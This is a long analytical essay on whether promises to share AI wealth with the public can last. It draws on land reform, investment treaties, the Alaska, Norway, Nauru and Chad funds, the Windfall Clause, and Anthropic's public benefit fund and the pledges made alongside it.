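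Land reform can attract broad support because the owners' claims may be unjust. In 1913 South Africa barred Black people from buying land in most of the country. In Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, a 1930 law reserved about half the land for a small white minority. Supporters of redistribution argue that protecting these titles rewards the original taking simply because it happened long ago. Even Robert Nozick, a philosopher known for defending property against the state, held that a title is just only if its history is just, and that past injustices call for correction.

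Opponents reply that many current owners bought their land and did not take it from anyone, and that a seizure makes every other title less secure, so people invest less. From 2000 Zimbabwe's government took most of the country's white-owned commercial farms, usually without paying for the land, and gave some of the best to its allies. By 2008 the tobacco crop had fallen by about four-fifths. It passed its old record a decade later, with small farmers growing much of it, but Zimbabweans went through hunger and hyperinflation in between.

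Japan's reform after the Second World War went far better. Under pressure from the American occupation, the government bought about a third of the country's farmland and sold it to the tenants who worked it. It paid landlords fixed prices, but inflation made the payments almost worthless. The reform broke the landlords' power and has lasted, though economists disagree about how much it raised farm output.

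The case for correcting an earlier injustice seems sound, but Zimbabwe shows how easily a government can use it to reward its friends. A future government could make a similar case against AI shares, since companies trained their models on the work of many people they never paid. A fund that pays everyone, including those people, would be easier to defend against that argument than one that benefits a small group.

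Compensation has another weakness, even when the state pays in full. Suppose a government's threats push down the market price of a public fund's AI shares, and the government then forces the fund to sell at that price a year before a windfall. The public would receive the legally required price but lose most of the benefits it was promised.

### Treaties and arbitration

Investment treaties let foreign investors bring claims against a government before international arbitrators instead of its own courts. *Obsolescence of the Obsolescing Bargain* argues that governments can therefore no longer easily renegotiate a contract when prices soar or a mine proves unexpectedly rich, and should plan for such events in the original terms. Investors appear to value this protection. *What Type of FDI Is Attracted by Bilateral Investment Treaties?* found that in Central and Eastern Europe, new treaties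 had a stronger effect on investment with high sunk costs, which is the most exposed to renegotiation because investors can't easily withdraw it.

Winning a case is easier than collecting the money. Venezuela took control of several foreign oil projects in 2007, when oil prices were high. Arbitrators awarded ConocoPhillips about $8.7 billion in 2019, and the company then had to pursue Venezuelan assets through American courts. Countries can also withdraw from the World Bank's arbitration convention, as Bolivia did in 2007. Many treaties keep protecting existing investments for ten to twenty years after a country cancels the treaty. Although that is a long time for a mining company, it is short for a promise meant to last two centuries.

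A more basic problem for a public fund is that the treaties protect only foreigners. American citizens who own shares in an American company through an American fund have no treaty claim against their own government.

### Spreading assets across countries

Spreading investments across countries has the clearest record of success. Russia made up about 6% of the world's stock market at the end of 1899, according to Dimson and colleagues. Someone who had invested only in Russia lost everything in the 1917 revolution. If Russia's share was still the same by then, an investor who held the whole world market lost about 6%, which lowers the average return over 126 years by only about 0.05 percentage points a year.

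For much of that time, few people could have held such a portfolio. Investors mostly bought shares in their own country, and Britain kept exchange controls until 1979, as MoneyWeek's *Why optimistic investors will triumph over doom and gloom* points out. Foreign holdings also risk seizure in wartime. During the First World War, the United States seized German-owned companies, including the drug maker Bayer's American business, which it auctioned in 1918.

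Spreading money across the world's markets also gives less protection than it used to, because American shares now make up about 62% of the world market by value (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*). The yearbook reports that shares beat bonds and cash in all 21 countries with continuous records, but this comparison leaves out Russia and China, whose records have gaps.

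If a fund for sharing AI's wealth sells nine-tenths of its AI shares and buys a portfolio spread around the world, no single government can easily ruin it, but it keeps only a tenth of its direct claim on a windfall. Moving the fund abroad while keeping the shares wouldn't help much, because an AI company's home government could still tax, regulate or nationalise the company.

### Owners who vote

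A government that seizes property usually needs allies. Bucheli and Decker, in *Expropriations of foreign property and political alliances*, reviewed cases from twentieth-century Africa and Latin America and identified three kinds of ally, each expecting a reward: organised labour, domestic business owners, and parts of the civil service or ruling party. Foreign owners are easy targets because they cannot vote, so taking property from millions of voters ought to be harder.

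There is little direct evidence that wide share ownership deters governments from taking companies. When Margaret Thatcher's government sold British Telecom in 1984, about two million people bought shares, and the opposition Labour Party gradually dropped its plans to take the company back. But Labour was also losing elections and moving towards the centre, so the number of shareholders may not explain much of the change.

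Having many owners does not always protect property from the state. Northern Rock had roughly 150,000 small shareholders when the British government nationalised the bank in 2008, during the financial crisis. An independent valuer later decided that they should receive nothing, because the law required him to value the bank as if it had no state support. The shareholders challenged these terms in the British courts and then at the European Court of Human Rights, and lost. They were a tiny fraction of the electorate, and most taxpayers did not want to pay them.

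Voters also sell their shares. Russia gave privatisation vouchers to almost every citizen in 1992, and many people soon sold them, often to company managers and investment funds. Within a few years, a small group controlled much of the country's industry. For ownership to protect a promise over generations, most voters need a stake they notice and can't sell.

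## Public funds that pay citizens from a windfall

Since 1982, Alaska has paid nearly all its residents an equal annual dividend from the Alaska Permanent Fund, a sovereign wealth fund, or state-owned investment fund, built on oil money. Residents cannot sell their right to future payments. The fund is the closest historical precedent for an AI dividend. Senator Bernie Sanders cited it, along with Norway's fund, in support of a plan for the American government to own half of the major AI companies, as Cameron recounts in *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026).

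A fund that pays citizens from a windfall has to protect both its principal, the money it invests, and its payout, the money people receive. A state can end the payout by taking the principal, or by leaving the principal invested and spending the income on something else.

### Alaska's principal

Alaskans created the Alaska Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending their constitution, shortly before the state began receiving large oil revenues. At least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from oil, gas and mining goes into the fund's principal, which the state may invest but not spend. Governor Jay Hammond, who proposed the fund, wanted to save for later generations and to stop politicians from wasting the money. Spending the principal would require another constitutional amendment, approved by two-thirds of each house of the legislature and then by a majority of voters.

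Alaska's Permanent Fund received its first deposit, $734,000, in February 1977, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). By June 2026 the fund held $91.9 billion, or about $124,000 per resident. The state constitution protects only the principal. This was about $73.8 billion, including unrealised gains, while another $18.1 billion was in an earnings reserve that holds investment income, according to APFC (2026), the state corporation that manages the fund. A simple majority of the legislature can spend the reserve (APFC, 2025 annual report).

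Inflation also weakens the protection. The legislature is supposed to move enough money from the reserve into the principal each year to keep up with prices, but APFC's *Inside the Principal & ERA* reports that the legislature moved nothing for this purpose in fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The 2026 transfer would have been about $1.5 billion. That money is still in the fund's reserve, which a simple majority can spend. If the transfers never resumed and prices rose 2.5% a year, today's protected principal would lose 92% of its purchasing power in a century.

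### The dividend formula

A statute sets the dividend. The state adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21% of the total, and divides half of the result equally among eligible residents:

dividend = 0.5 × 0.21 × (Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃ + Y₄ + Y₅)/N,

where the Ys are the five yearly incomes and N is the number of eligible people. This pays out slightly more than half of the fund's average annual income. An earlier plan would have paid more to people who had lived in Alaska longer, but the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1982 for treating residents unequally.

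Alaskans became attached to the dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83% opposed using some of the fund's earnings to balance the state budget, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska 1999 ballot measures*. But oil prices fell sharply in the mid-2010s, and Alaska had no income tax or general sales tax to make up for the lost revenue. In 2016 the legislature approved the usual transfer for dividends, about $1.36 billion, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed nearly half of it. Overriding the veto required three-quarters of legislators. The legislature met in July but never voted on an override. Residents received $1,022 each instead of the roughly $2,000 the formula would have given them.

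State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. The constitution sends the fund's income to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law". They argued that the dividend statute was such a law, so the money should go to residents without a yearly vote that a governor could veto.

The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution generally bans laws that reserve state revenue for a particular purpose. The judges held that the 1976 amendment made an exception for money going into the fund but not for money coming out, and they found no sign that legislators or voters had intended a wider one. The dividend therefore needs legislative approval every year, like other spending, and the governor can veto it.

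The people who wrote the state constitution in the 1950s called earmarking "a fiscal evil" because it takes decisions away from elected officials. Keeping those decisions with elected officials is a reasonable democratic principle, but it rules out the kind of binding promise that would make a dividend safe. The state's lawyers raised this problem as early as 1983, and the legislature approved the money each year, apparently to avoid it. Full payments continued for more than thirty years because oil revenue was good and politicians chose to make them, and an observer in 2015 could easily have mistaken that habit for a legal guarantee.

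### Dividends since the cut

| Year | Dividend under the formula | Dividend paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about $2,000 | $1,022 | 51% |
| 2019 | about $2,910 | $1,606 | 55% |
| 2025 | about $3,892 | $1,000 | 26% |
| 2026 | about $3,650 | $1,200 | 33% |

The 2019 estimate comes from *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (2026) by Brad Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, and the 2025 estimate comes from the Alaska Governor's Office's *FY2026 Proposed Budget*. The 2026 payment includes $200 of energy relief, which the state could afford because the Iran war had pushed up oil prices. The 2025 dividend of $1,000 was the lowest ever after adjusting for inflation, as Sabbatini noted in *Payment of $1,200 PFDs begins Oct. 1* (2026). The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but that was worth about $3,300 in 2025 money, according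 to the Juneau Empire's *$1,000 PFD approved by legislative conference committee*.

Since the 2019 fiscal year, the state has taken a yearly draw from the fund, now 5% of the fund's average value over five of the previous six years. The draw pays for dividends and public services, and supplies about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue. A $1,000 dividend costs $674 million, about a sixth of the current $4 billion draw. The formula dividend would cost $2.4 billion, or 60% of the draw.

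The voting rules also favour a small dividend. Sabbatini explains in *$1,200 dividend, $144M education funding boost in compromise state budget* that a balanced budget needs only a majority in each house, but one that draws on the state's main budget reserve to cover a deficit needs three-quarters. Governor Mike Dunleavy's proposal to pay the full dividend set by the formula in 2026 included a $1.5 billion deficit.

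Keithley argues that cutting dividends to pay for government is hardest on poorer families. A household of four lost about $5,200 in 2019, whatever its income, whereas an income tax would have taken more from the rich. This is a good argument against using dividend cuts in place of taxes, but it doesn't settle how large the dividend should be, because poorer families also depend on the schools and health care that money from the fund pays for.

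Voters still have some influence. Dividends in the election years 2022, 2024 and 2026 were larger than those in the odd years on either side. Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reported this pattern before the 2026 dividend. In 2026, though, the only difference was $200 of energy relief.

Walker ran for governor again in 2026 and proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000 to each eligible Alaskan (KYUK, *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*, 2026). That equals ten years of $1,000 dividends, but $1,000 a year forever is worth $20,000 at a 5% discount rate, and Alaskans born later would receive nothing. The payment would cost a little over $6 billion, which a simple majority could take from the earnings reserve. Walker was not among the four leaders listed in the August primary (Stone, *Kreiss-Tomkins, Begich,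 Wilson and Bronson lead in governor primary results*, 2026). His proposal still shows a risk to any long promise, because the people alive today could vote to cash in a payment meant for every generation.

Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, who won the governorship, wants to amend the constitution to merge the principal and the reserve into one account. Keithley (2026) objects in *The fiscal amendment* that the state could then keep drawing money in bad years from what is now protected principal. Supporters of a merger, including the fund's trustees, reply that a constitutional limit on the yearly draw would protect the whole fund, whereas a legislative majority can now spend the entire reserve. They are right about the reserve, but a 5% draw would still shrink the fund if it earned less than 5% after inflation. Keithley would accept the merger only if the same amendment reserved a fixed share of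 each draw for dividends, preferably half, and tied the cap on state spending to the size of Alaska's private economy. Half of the draw would be less than the current formula calls for, but far more than the state has been paying.

### Norway's spending rule

Norway puts the state's income from oil and gas into the Government Pension Fund Global, which received its first deposit in 1996. An ordinary law governs the fund, and parliament decides each year how much to withdraw. Withdrawals go into the national budget, so Norwegians benefit through public services and lower taxes rather than individual cheques, and the fund pays no pensions despite its name.

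The spending rule is only a political guideline. It dates from 2001 and limits withdrawals, over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation, so that the principal keeps its value. The government first estimated this return at 4% and lowered the estimate to 3% from the 2018 budget, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. Governments may spend more in a recession and less in a boom, and withdrawals exceeded the expected return after the 2008 financial crisis and during the pandemic.

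So far the guideline has held. The Norwegian government planned in *The National Budget 2026* to spend 579 billion kroner, or 2.8% of the fund, and lowered the share to 2.7% in *The Revised National Budget*. The 579 billion kroner comes to about 100,000 kroner (roughly $10,000) per resident, about eight times what each Alaskan received. Even Alaska's whole draw, including the part that pays for services, is only about $5,000 per resident.

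The cut to 3% gave up a lot of potential spending but no existing spending, because withdrawals were already close to 3% when the government changed the rule. According to the IMF, the fund was worth about 490% of Norway's mainland economy in 2024, so one percentage point of the fund is nearly 5% of that economy every year. The rule would be harder to follow if the fund fell by half and stayed there. The government would then have to cut spending or raise taxes to keep to the rule, and the constitution doesn't require it to.

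The difference between the two funds' withdrawal rates matters more as time passes. Suppose both funds earned 4% a year after inflation and received no new oil money. Withdrawing 5% a year would leave 37% of a fund's real value after a century, while withdrawing 3% would make it 2.7 times as large. Alaska could obey its constitution's ban on spending the principal and still slowly use up the fund's real value by withdrawing too much.

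### Nauru's phosphate trust

Nauru, a Pacific island of about 10,000 people, made its fortune from phosphate, a mineral used in fertiliser. After independence in 1968 it took over the mines and put part of the income into the Nauru Phosphate Royalties Trust, to support the islanders once the phosphate ran out. Nauru's constitution barred withdrawals from the trust's long-term fund while mining could still meet the islanders' needs.

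The ban on withdrawals didn't prevent bad investments. The trust bought hotels and office buildings around the Pacific, lost money to fraud, and in 1993 backed a London musical about Leonardo da Vinci that closed within weeks. The government also ran large deficits and borrowed against the trust's property. By one widely cited estimate, the trust's value fell from A$1.3 billion in 1991 to A$138 million in 2002, a loss of about 18% a year. Creditors then took over its best-known building, a Melbourne office tower, and sold it.

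The losses went on for years because the same small group of politicians controlled the government and chose the trustees, and the public saw few reliable accounts. Nobody had to seize the fund or repeal its protection. Alaska's fund publishes audited accounts every year and invests around the world, and these practices probably protect its principal as much as the state's constitution does.

When Nauru started a new trust fund in 2015, foreign donors contributed to it and gained a say in how it was run.

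### Chad's fund for future generations

Chad lost its fund even faster. In the late 1990s, a group of oil companies led by Exxon wanted to build a pipeline from Chad through Cameroon to the sea. The World Bank agreed to support the project if Chad used its oil income to reduce poverty. A 1999 law therefore set aside 10% of oil royalties and dividends for future generations and directed most of the rest to areas such as health and education. The oil companies' payments went into an account in London, and a committee that included members of civil society had to approve the spending.

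Oil began to flow in 2003. By late 2005 President Idriss Déby faced a rebellion and was short of money, and Chad's parliament voted to abolish the future generations fund and let the government spend more of the oil income on security. Déby signed the change in January 2006. The World Bank suspended its loans and had the London account frozen, but Déby threatened to shut down oil production. The compromise the two sides reached that July did not restore the fund, which had held only about $36 million. In 2008 Chad repaid the bank's pipeline loans early, and the arrangement ended.

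This was the obsolescing bargain again, with the World Bank in the investor's position. The bank had power over Chad while the pipeline needed its support. Once the oil flowed, Chad had its own income and could pay the bank to leave. As the bank's critics had predicted, the law Chad passed to obtain the loan did not survive once the loan had served its purpose.

The fund also lacked defenders at home, because most of its beneficiaries were not yet born and no living Chadian received a payment from it. Defenders might not have saved it anyway, since a government fighting for its survival cares little about the next election and even less about what happens in a century.

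### Argentina's private pensions

A government can take over savings even when each saver has an individual account. In 1994, Argentina let workers pay their pension contributions into individual accounts in privately managed funds. By 2008 the funds held about $30 billion for more than nine million people. That October, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner proposed transferring all of it to the state pension system. Within about two months, Congress had passed the law and the transfer had taken effect.

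The government said it was protecting workers from the financial crisis and from managers who charged high fees. Opponents said it needed cash to pay its debts. Both claims were probably true, since many workers had lost money to fees, and the state gained control of their savings and all future contributions. In exchange for their share of a portfolio, workers received a promise of a state pension, which depended on what later governments decided to pay.

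The state had already taken part of the savings. In 2001 it pressed the pension funds to swap their government bonds for new debt on worse terms, and then defaulted.

In 2010, Hungary announced that anyone who kept a private pension account would stop earning a state pension, and about 97% of account holders gave up their accounts. In 2014, Poland took roughly half the assets of its private pension funds, mostly government bonds, and then cancelled the bonds. In all three countries, the government could describe the takeover as a swap of one pension for another, which made it easier to defend than a plain seizure.

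### Does the principal outlast the payout?

Alaska's experience suggests that a fund's principal will outlast its payout rule. Norway has also kept its principal while revising its spending rule, but Nauru and Chad lost theirs. The most likely explanation is that Alaska could cover its deficits by cutting dividends and Norway has never been desperate for money, while Nauru ran out of income and Chad was fighting a war. A flexible payout can save the principal in a crisis, but the people who were counting on the payout lose income. If a dividend has replaced their wages, a cut of three-quarters is a disaster for them even if the fund is at a record high.

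Barring legislators from spending a fund's principal can make the payout less safe. Alaska's legislators can't spend most of the fund, so when they need money they turn to its income, and the dividend is among the largest items they can cut. The law would have been stronger if the constitution had guaranteed residents a fixed share of each draw from the fund, so that politicians could increase spending on services only by drawing more for residents too.

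Payments that reach most voters seem hard to abolish, but they can lose their value. Alaska has paid a dividend every year from 1982 to 2026, including the years of deep deficits. In December 2010, Iran cut subsidies on fuel and bread and began paying almost everyone 455,000 rials a month instead. The government found it difficult to remove even well-off people from the list, but it left the amount unchanged for years. Prices had risen roughly tenfold by the end of 2021, so the payment that most recipients still received had lost about nine-tenths of its purchasing power.

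All this evidence is recent, since even Kuwait's sovereign wealth fund, usually considered the oldest, dates from 1953. The fund survived Iraq's invasion in 1990 because its assets were abroad, though the government spent a large part of them on the war and rebuilding. Texas has had a permanent school fund since 1854, but that fund doesn't pay individuals.

Alaska's fund has gone fifty years without a raid on its principal, which rules out only hazard rates above about 6% a year. Its dividend formula lasted about 34 years before the first cut, which suggests a hazard rate of about 3% a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07% to 11%. Combining the four funds wouldn't give a reliable rate either, because they aren't a representative sample. Norway's is famous for succeeding, and Nauru's and Chad's are famous for failing.

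## Pledges by AI companies and plans for public ownership

Alaska and Norway built their funds from oil that already belonged to the public. AI companies belong to their shareholders, so a public fund needs either a gift from the companies or a law that gives the state part ownership. The companies have so far offered a few per cent of their shares, while Senator Sanders wants the public to own half.

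### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies sign a contract to donate part of any extremely large future profits. It suggested a rough threshold of a yearly profit, before income tax, equal to 1% of the world's economic output. This threshold rises with prices and the economy, so inflation can't erode it as it eroded the interest on consols.

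The company's payment would rise in brackets, like an income tax. World output is now roughly $120 trillion a year. The table applies illustrative rates to a company that makes $3 trillion in one year.

| Part of the profit, as a share of world output | In dollars | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | first $120 billion | 0% | nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | next $1.08 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
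| 1% to 10% | remaining $1.8 trillion | 20% | $360 billion |
| Above 10% | none | 50% | nothing |

The company would owe about $371 billion, or 12% of its profit. Divided equally among everyone alive, that is about $45 each.

No company has come close to such a profit. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, made about $300 billion before tax in 2022, one of the most profitable years any company has had, and would have owed about $2 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, as Sataua reported. At that rate, its yearly revenue would be $32.6 billion, and it would need a yearly profit about 37 times that to reach the 1% threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues included small payments below the threshold for legal and strategic reasons. Small payments would get a company used to paying and would expose a breach before the sums became enormous.

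The brackets make the public's income depend on how many companies share the windfall. One company with profits of 9% of world output would owe 1.6% of world output. Ten companies with 0.9% each would owe a total of 0.08%, a twentieth as much, although their combined profits are the same. A company near the threshold would have a good reason to split itself up, unless the contract counted the parts together.

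Profit is also a poor measure of how rich a company has made its owners. A company can spend all its income on new data centres and report no profit while its share price rises sharply. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it joined the stock market, but under a Windfall Clause it would have paid the public nothing.

### Who could enforce the contract

O'Keefe and colleagues concluded that American law allows an ordinary company to promise to give away billions, even though its directors must act in its interests. The promise costs little in expectation because a windfall is unlikely, and it can improve relations with staff, customers and governments. American courts have generally accepted moderate corporate gifts since 1953, when New Jersey's highest court upheld a manufacturer's $1,500 donation to Princeton University.

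This argument gets weaker as AI gets better. If a company has a 1% chance of making the $3 trillion profit, the expected cost of that year's payment is $3.7 billion. At a 20% chance, it is $74 billion, and shareholders have a much stronger case against signing. A public benefit corporation such as Anthropic is freer to sign, because its directors must also weigh its public purpose. OpenAI helped fund the 2020 proposal, but no leading AI company is known to have signed a Windfall Clause, and the cheapest time to sign one has probably passed.

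A promise to make a gift is often unenforceable in American law because each side of a contract normally has to give something, although courts make exceptions for some charitable pledges. In the proposal, the company's contract is with a "distributor", the organisation that would receive the money and pass it on. The distributor could promise to manage the payments in return, and could then sue if the company didn't pay. Companies could also exchange promises with one another. A rival that had lost the race could then sue the winner, and would have the lawyers and the motive to do so.

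Ordinary people would probably have no right to sue unless the contract gave them one. They would depend on the distributor to sue, much as the public depended on the attorney general in the Barnes case. If the company's friends ran the distributor, they could agree to settle a $371 billion debt for a tenth of it.

A company could also try to move its profits out of reach. In 2017 Google legally moved about €20 billion through a Dutch company to Bermuda to reduce its taxes. An AI company could similarly sell its best model cheaply to an affiliate that hadn't signed the clause, so the contract would need to cover every affiliate. It would also need to require anyone who buys the company's main assets to take on the promise, because someone who buys only the assets usually doesn't inherit the debts. Reincorporating in another state is less of a problem because the company keeps its debts, and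 a merged company inherits the debts of both sides.

### When companies would join

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) argued in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that companies might sign such a clause out of self-interest, because sharing the prize makes a race to build powerful AI less dangerous. They adapted an earlier model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which each company chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The most capable company wins unless a rival overtakes it by giving up more safety. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave everyone with nothing.

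Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and everyone knows it. To overtake, the runner-up must accept a safety level of s − Δ, and if it wins, its expected payoff is also s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s, where e, the "enmity", measures how bad it is for a company when a rival wins. At 0 it doesn't mind at all, and at 1 it minds as much as it would mind a disaster. The runner-up has no reason to overtake as long as

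s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1. The more the companies hate losing, the more safety precautions the leader has to skip.

A Windfall Clause commits the winner to give away a share τ of the prize. The companies care somewhat about where the money goes, and a second kind of enmity, w, measures how bad they think the donations are on the same scale from 0 to 1. The clause has the same effect on the race as reducing e to

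e(1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

The table shows an example race with e = 0.8 and Δ = 0.2. A company's payoff would be 1 if it won safely and kept the whole prize.

| Clause | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Half the prize, to causes the companies like (w = 0.2) | 45% | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| 79% of the prize, to the same causes | 100% | 0.84 | 0.67 |
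| Half the prize, to causes they dislike (w = 0.8) | 30% | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Both companies do better if they pledge most of the prize to causes they like, because part of a safe prize is worth much more than all of a prize that will probably be destroyed. But the leading company won't sign the pledge if it dislikes the recipients as much as it dislikes losing. It also has little reason to sign if it is so far ahead that it can take full safety precautions anyway.

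Bova and colleagues found that companies gain from signing under a wide range of conditions, and gain most when the race is most dangerous. These results assume that no company can earn a windfall without risking disaster. A company that could would have much less reason to sign.

In this design, the clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed. No company therefore has to fear being the only one to pay, but a single refusal cancels everyone's promise to the public. A start-up founded after the signing could do the same unless the contract fixed the list of companies in advance.

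The model also gives limited support to the idea that companies would keep their promises. Bova and colleagues tested whether companies would want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead, and found that they rarely would. But the danger for the public comes after a company has won. In the example with full safety, the winner's payoff is 0.84 if it pays and 1 if it keeps everything. The race is over by then, so breaking the promise can't make the race more dangerous. Bova and colleagues recognised that a winner might even become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings. They answered that companies have strong reasons to find a credible way to bind themselves, which is true, but having reasons to find one doesn't provide it.

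### Could the clause make a race worse?

Larks, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued in 2023 that a Windfall Clause could worsen a race between AI companies by shifting control of the winnings from shareholders to executives. Shareholders of a listed company often own shares in its rivals too, through index funds, so they lose little if a rival wins. But executives decide how fast their company goes, and if they also chose where the donations went, they would control a vast fortune only if their company won.

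Bova and colleagues' model can represent part of this objection. Suppose the winner's managers control the donations and value them as highly as profits, while the losers dislike the donations as much as they dislike losing. The winner then gets s and the losers get (1 − e)s, as they would without a clause, so the clause does not improve safety. It reduces safety if the managers would otherwise own only 2% of the windfall and the clause also gives them control of a fifth of it.

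The remedy is to take the choice of recipients away from managers. If every company had to pay into the same independent fund, and the fund had to divide the money equally among everyone, an executive would gain no influence over the donations by winning. O'Keefe and colleagues required that a distributor be protected from improper influence, but they also wanted AI companies to accept the distributor. Those aims conflict because a company is more likely to sign if it likes the recipients, and managers will usually like recipients they chose themselves.

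Larks's objection applies more strongly to the pledges that companies and their founders have actually made, because the people who made them still decide where the money goes.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has given its fund shares instead of a claim on profits, which avoids some of the weaknesses of the Windfall Clause. Nobody has to define profit, and the stake grows in value before the company pays any dividends. Canelakes reported from the stock-market filing that the fund received 846.8 million shares. This was 5% of the total on 30 June, including shares the company had promised but not yet issued. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) identifies them as Class N shares. According to the Anthropic filing, these have the same rights as ordinary Class A shares, apart from voting and conversion.

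Anthropic announced the fund on 18 October and made the 5% subject to stockholder approval. The completed transfer implies that stockholders approved it, though Canelakes reported the transfer without mentioning a vote. Anthropic was still private in October, so its existing investors, founders and staff would have made that decision. People who have bought shares since then knew about the fund, so they have little reason to complain that it reduces their stake.

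The share sale has already reduced the fund's percentage of the company. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed with 1.127 billion shares sold at $83 each, although existing holders may have sold some of them. At a company value of about $1.5 trillion, the fund's 846.8 million shares are about 4.7% of the total. That percentage will fall with each new issue unless someone adds to the fund's stake.

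Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in value above a baseline, which Canelakes reported as the $83 offer price. The first addition could come at about $124.50 a share, when the company would be worth roughly $2.25 trillion and the extra 2% about $45 billion. The shares closed at $87.64 on 23 November, which made the fund's existing stake worth about $74 billion.

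The announcement doesn't specify whether each later step requires a 50% rise on the previous one or a rise of half the original baseline. The difference is small at first, but if Anthropic's value rose tenfold, there would be five steps on the first reading and eighteen on the second. Adding 2% at each step would bring the fund's stake to 15% or 41% of the company, before any dilution. The first reading seems much more likely. Anthropic has said it will publish details of the milestones in the coming months.

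The board can choose not to make any of these additions, so the public can't count on them. The decision will also get harder each time, because the board will be giving away shares that have just become more valuable. If Anthropic wants people to believe in the later additions, it could sign a contract now to make them automatic.

The more serious weakness is that Anthropic owns the fund. When a company puts its own shares into a wholly owned subsidiary, it hasn't yet given anything away, and American accounting rules don't count those shares as outstanding in the group's accounts. Other shareholders give up value only when the fund passes shares or money to someone outside. If Anthropic closed the fund and cancelled the shares, every other shareholder would own a slightly larger part of the company, and the public would lose a benefit it had no legal right to.

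A sale of the company could have the same result. Merger agreements often cancel, without payment, shares that the target company holds in itself, including through wholly owned subsidiaries. A buyer could agree to treat the fund differently, but nobody outside the two companies would have a clear right to insist on it. Diversifying wouldn't protect the fund either while Anthropic owned it. If the fund replaced its shares with a global portfolio and Anthropic later went bankrupt, creditors could still reach the portfolio through Anthropic's ownership of the fund.

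Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. This is a useful limit, but the company can still spend its other money on politics, and this year it has given $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

The board still decides on every payout and has announced no timetable for the first one. Giving the fund a separate owner would fix most of these problems. Anthropic could keep the flexibility it wanted by moving the shares to independent trustees and letting them choose how to give, as long as neither they nor the company could take the money back. The transfer would be easiest now, because if the shares rise a hundredfold, handing them over will mean giving up trillions of dollars.

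### The founders and the staff

Anthropic's founders have pledged their own shares, so only they can keep or break the promise. Together they own about 1.69 billion shares, and the 80% they have pledged is worth 1.5 times as much as the fund. But they can revoke their pledges, and Canelakes reported that they haven't settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Restrictions may prevent them from selling some of their shares until November 2027.

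The company's structure makes the pledges easier to keep, because a founder needs to retain only 2% of the Class A shares he or she held at the offering to help decide how the founders' controlling share votes. The founders can therefore give away 80% without losing control. This removes a common excuse for delay, but it also means that they could keep running the company when they no longer own much of it.

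The Giving Pledge is the closest precedent. Since 2010, hundreds of very rich people have signed this public promise, also not legally binding, to give away at least half their wealth. In 2025 the Institute for Policy Studies, an American research group critical of large fortunes, judged that only eight of the 22 deceased American signatories had kept it. Some of the others may have left money to foundations that will give it away later. Even so, a pledge that someone can postpone until death often doesn't produce the promised gift. Anthropic's founders could make their own pledge far more credible by transferring a fixed part of their shares each year once the restrictions end.

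Under the staff programme, employees promise shares to charity and Anthropic promises to match them, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer staff. About half the staff take part. Canelakes cites an estimate by the technology news site TechCrunch that, at $95 a share, employees have pledged about $23 billion and the company will add about $53 billion. The average match would then be about 2.3 to one, so roughly two-thirds of the pledged value would have to come from staff who qualify for the higher rate.

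Anthropic's commitment to match employees' pledges is firmer than its promise to top up the fund. The matching terms are in formal plan documents and, according to Faisal, the company has reserved more than 550 million shares for pledges made before 30 September. Employees can't take back shares once they have donated them. But many will use donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity and let the donor recommend where it goes, and American law doesn't require these funds to pay out anything in a given year.

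Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. Pollard also cited an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. That is about 6% of what Americans gave to charity in 2025. The philosopher Peter Singer told Pollard that this was a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to reduce extreme poverty.

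These gifts will go to causes the donors choose, from global health to animal welfare. A worker who loses a job to AI has no claim on the money. The donors are generous people who are rich now, but their children may have other priorities, so the gifts are weak evidence about whether the public will have an income from AI in 2126.

### A public stake in the companies

A government stake could give citizens a more lasting claim. OpenAI has reportedly offered 1% to 5% of its shares to a fund for the American public, and Sanders's bill would require a 50% stake in the major AI companies.

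A 5% stake in a company worth $1.5 trillion comes to about $220 for each American. If the fund paid out 3% a year, as Norway's rule suggests, each person would get less than $7 a year. A 50% stake would pay about $66. To pay every American $10,000 a year at that rate, a fund would need about $114 trillion, which is comparable to the value of all the world's listed companies. Public ownership can replace wages only if AI companies become far more valuable than they are today, which is also when people are most likely to need the money.

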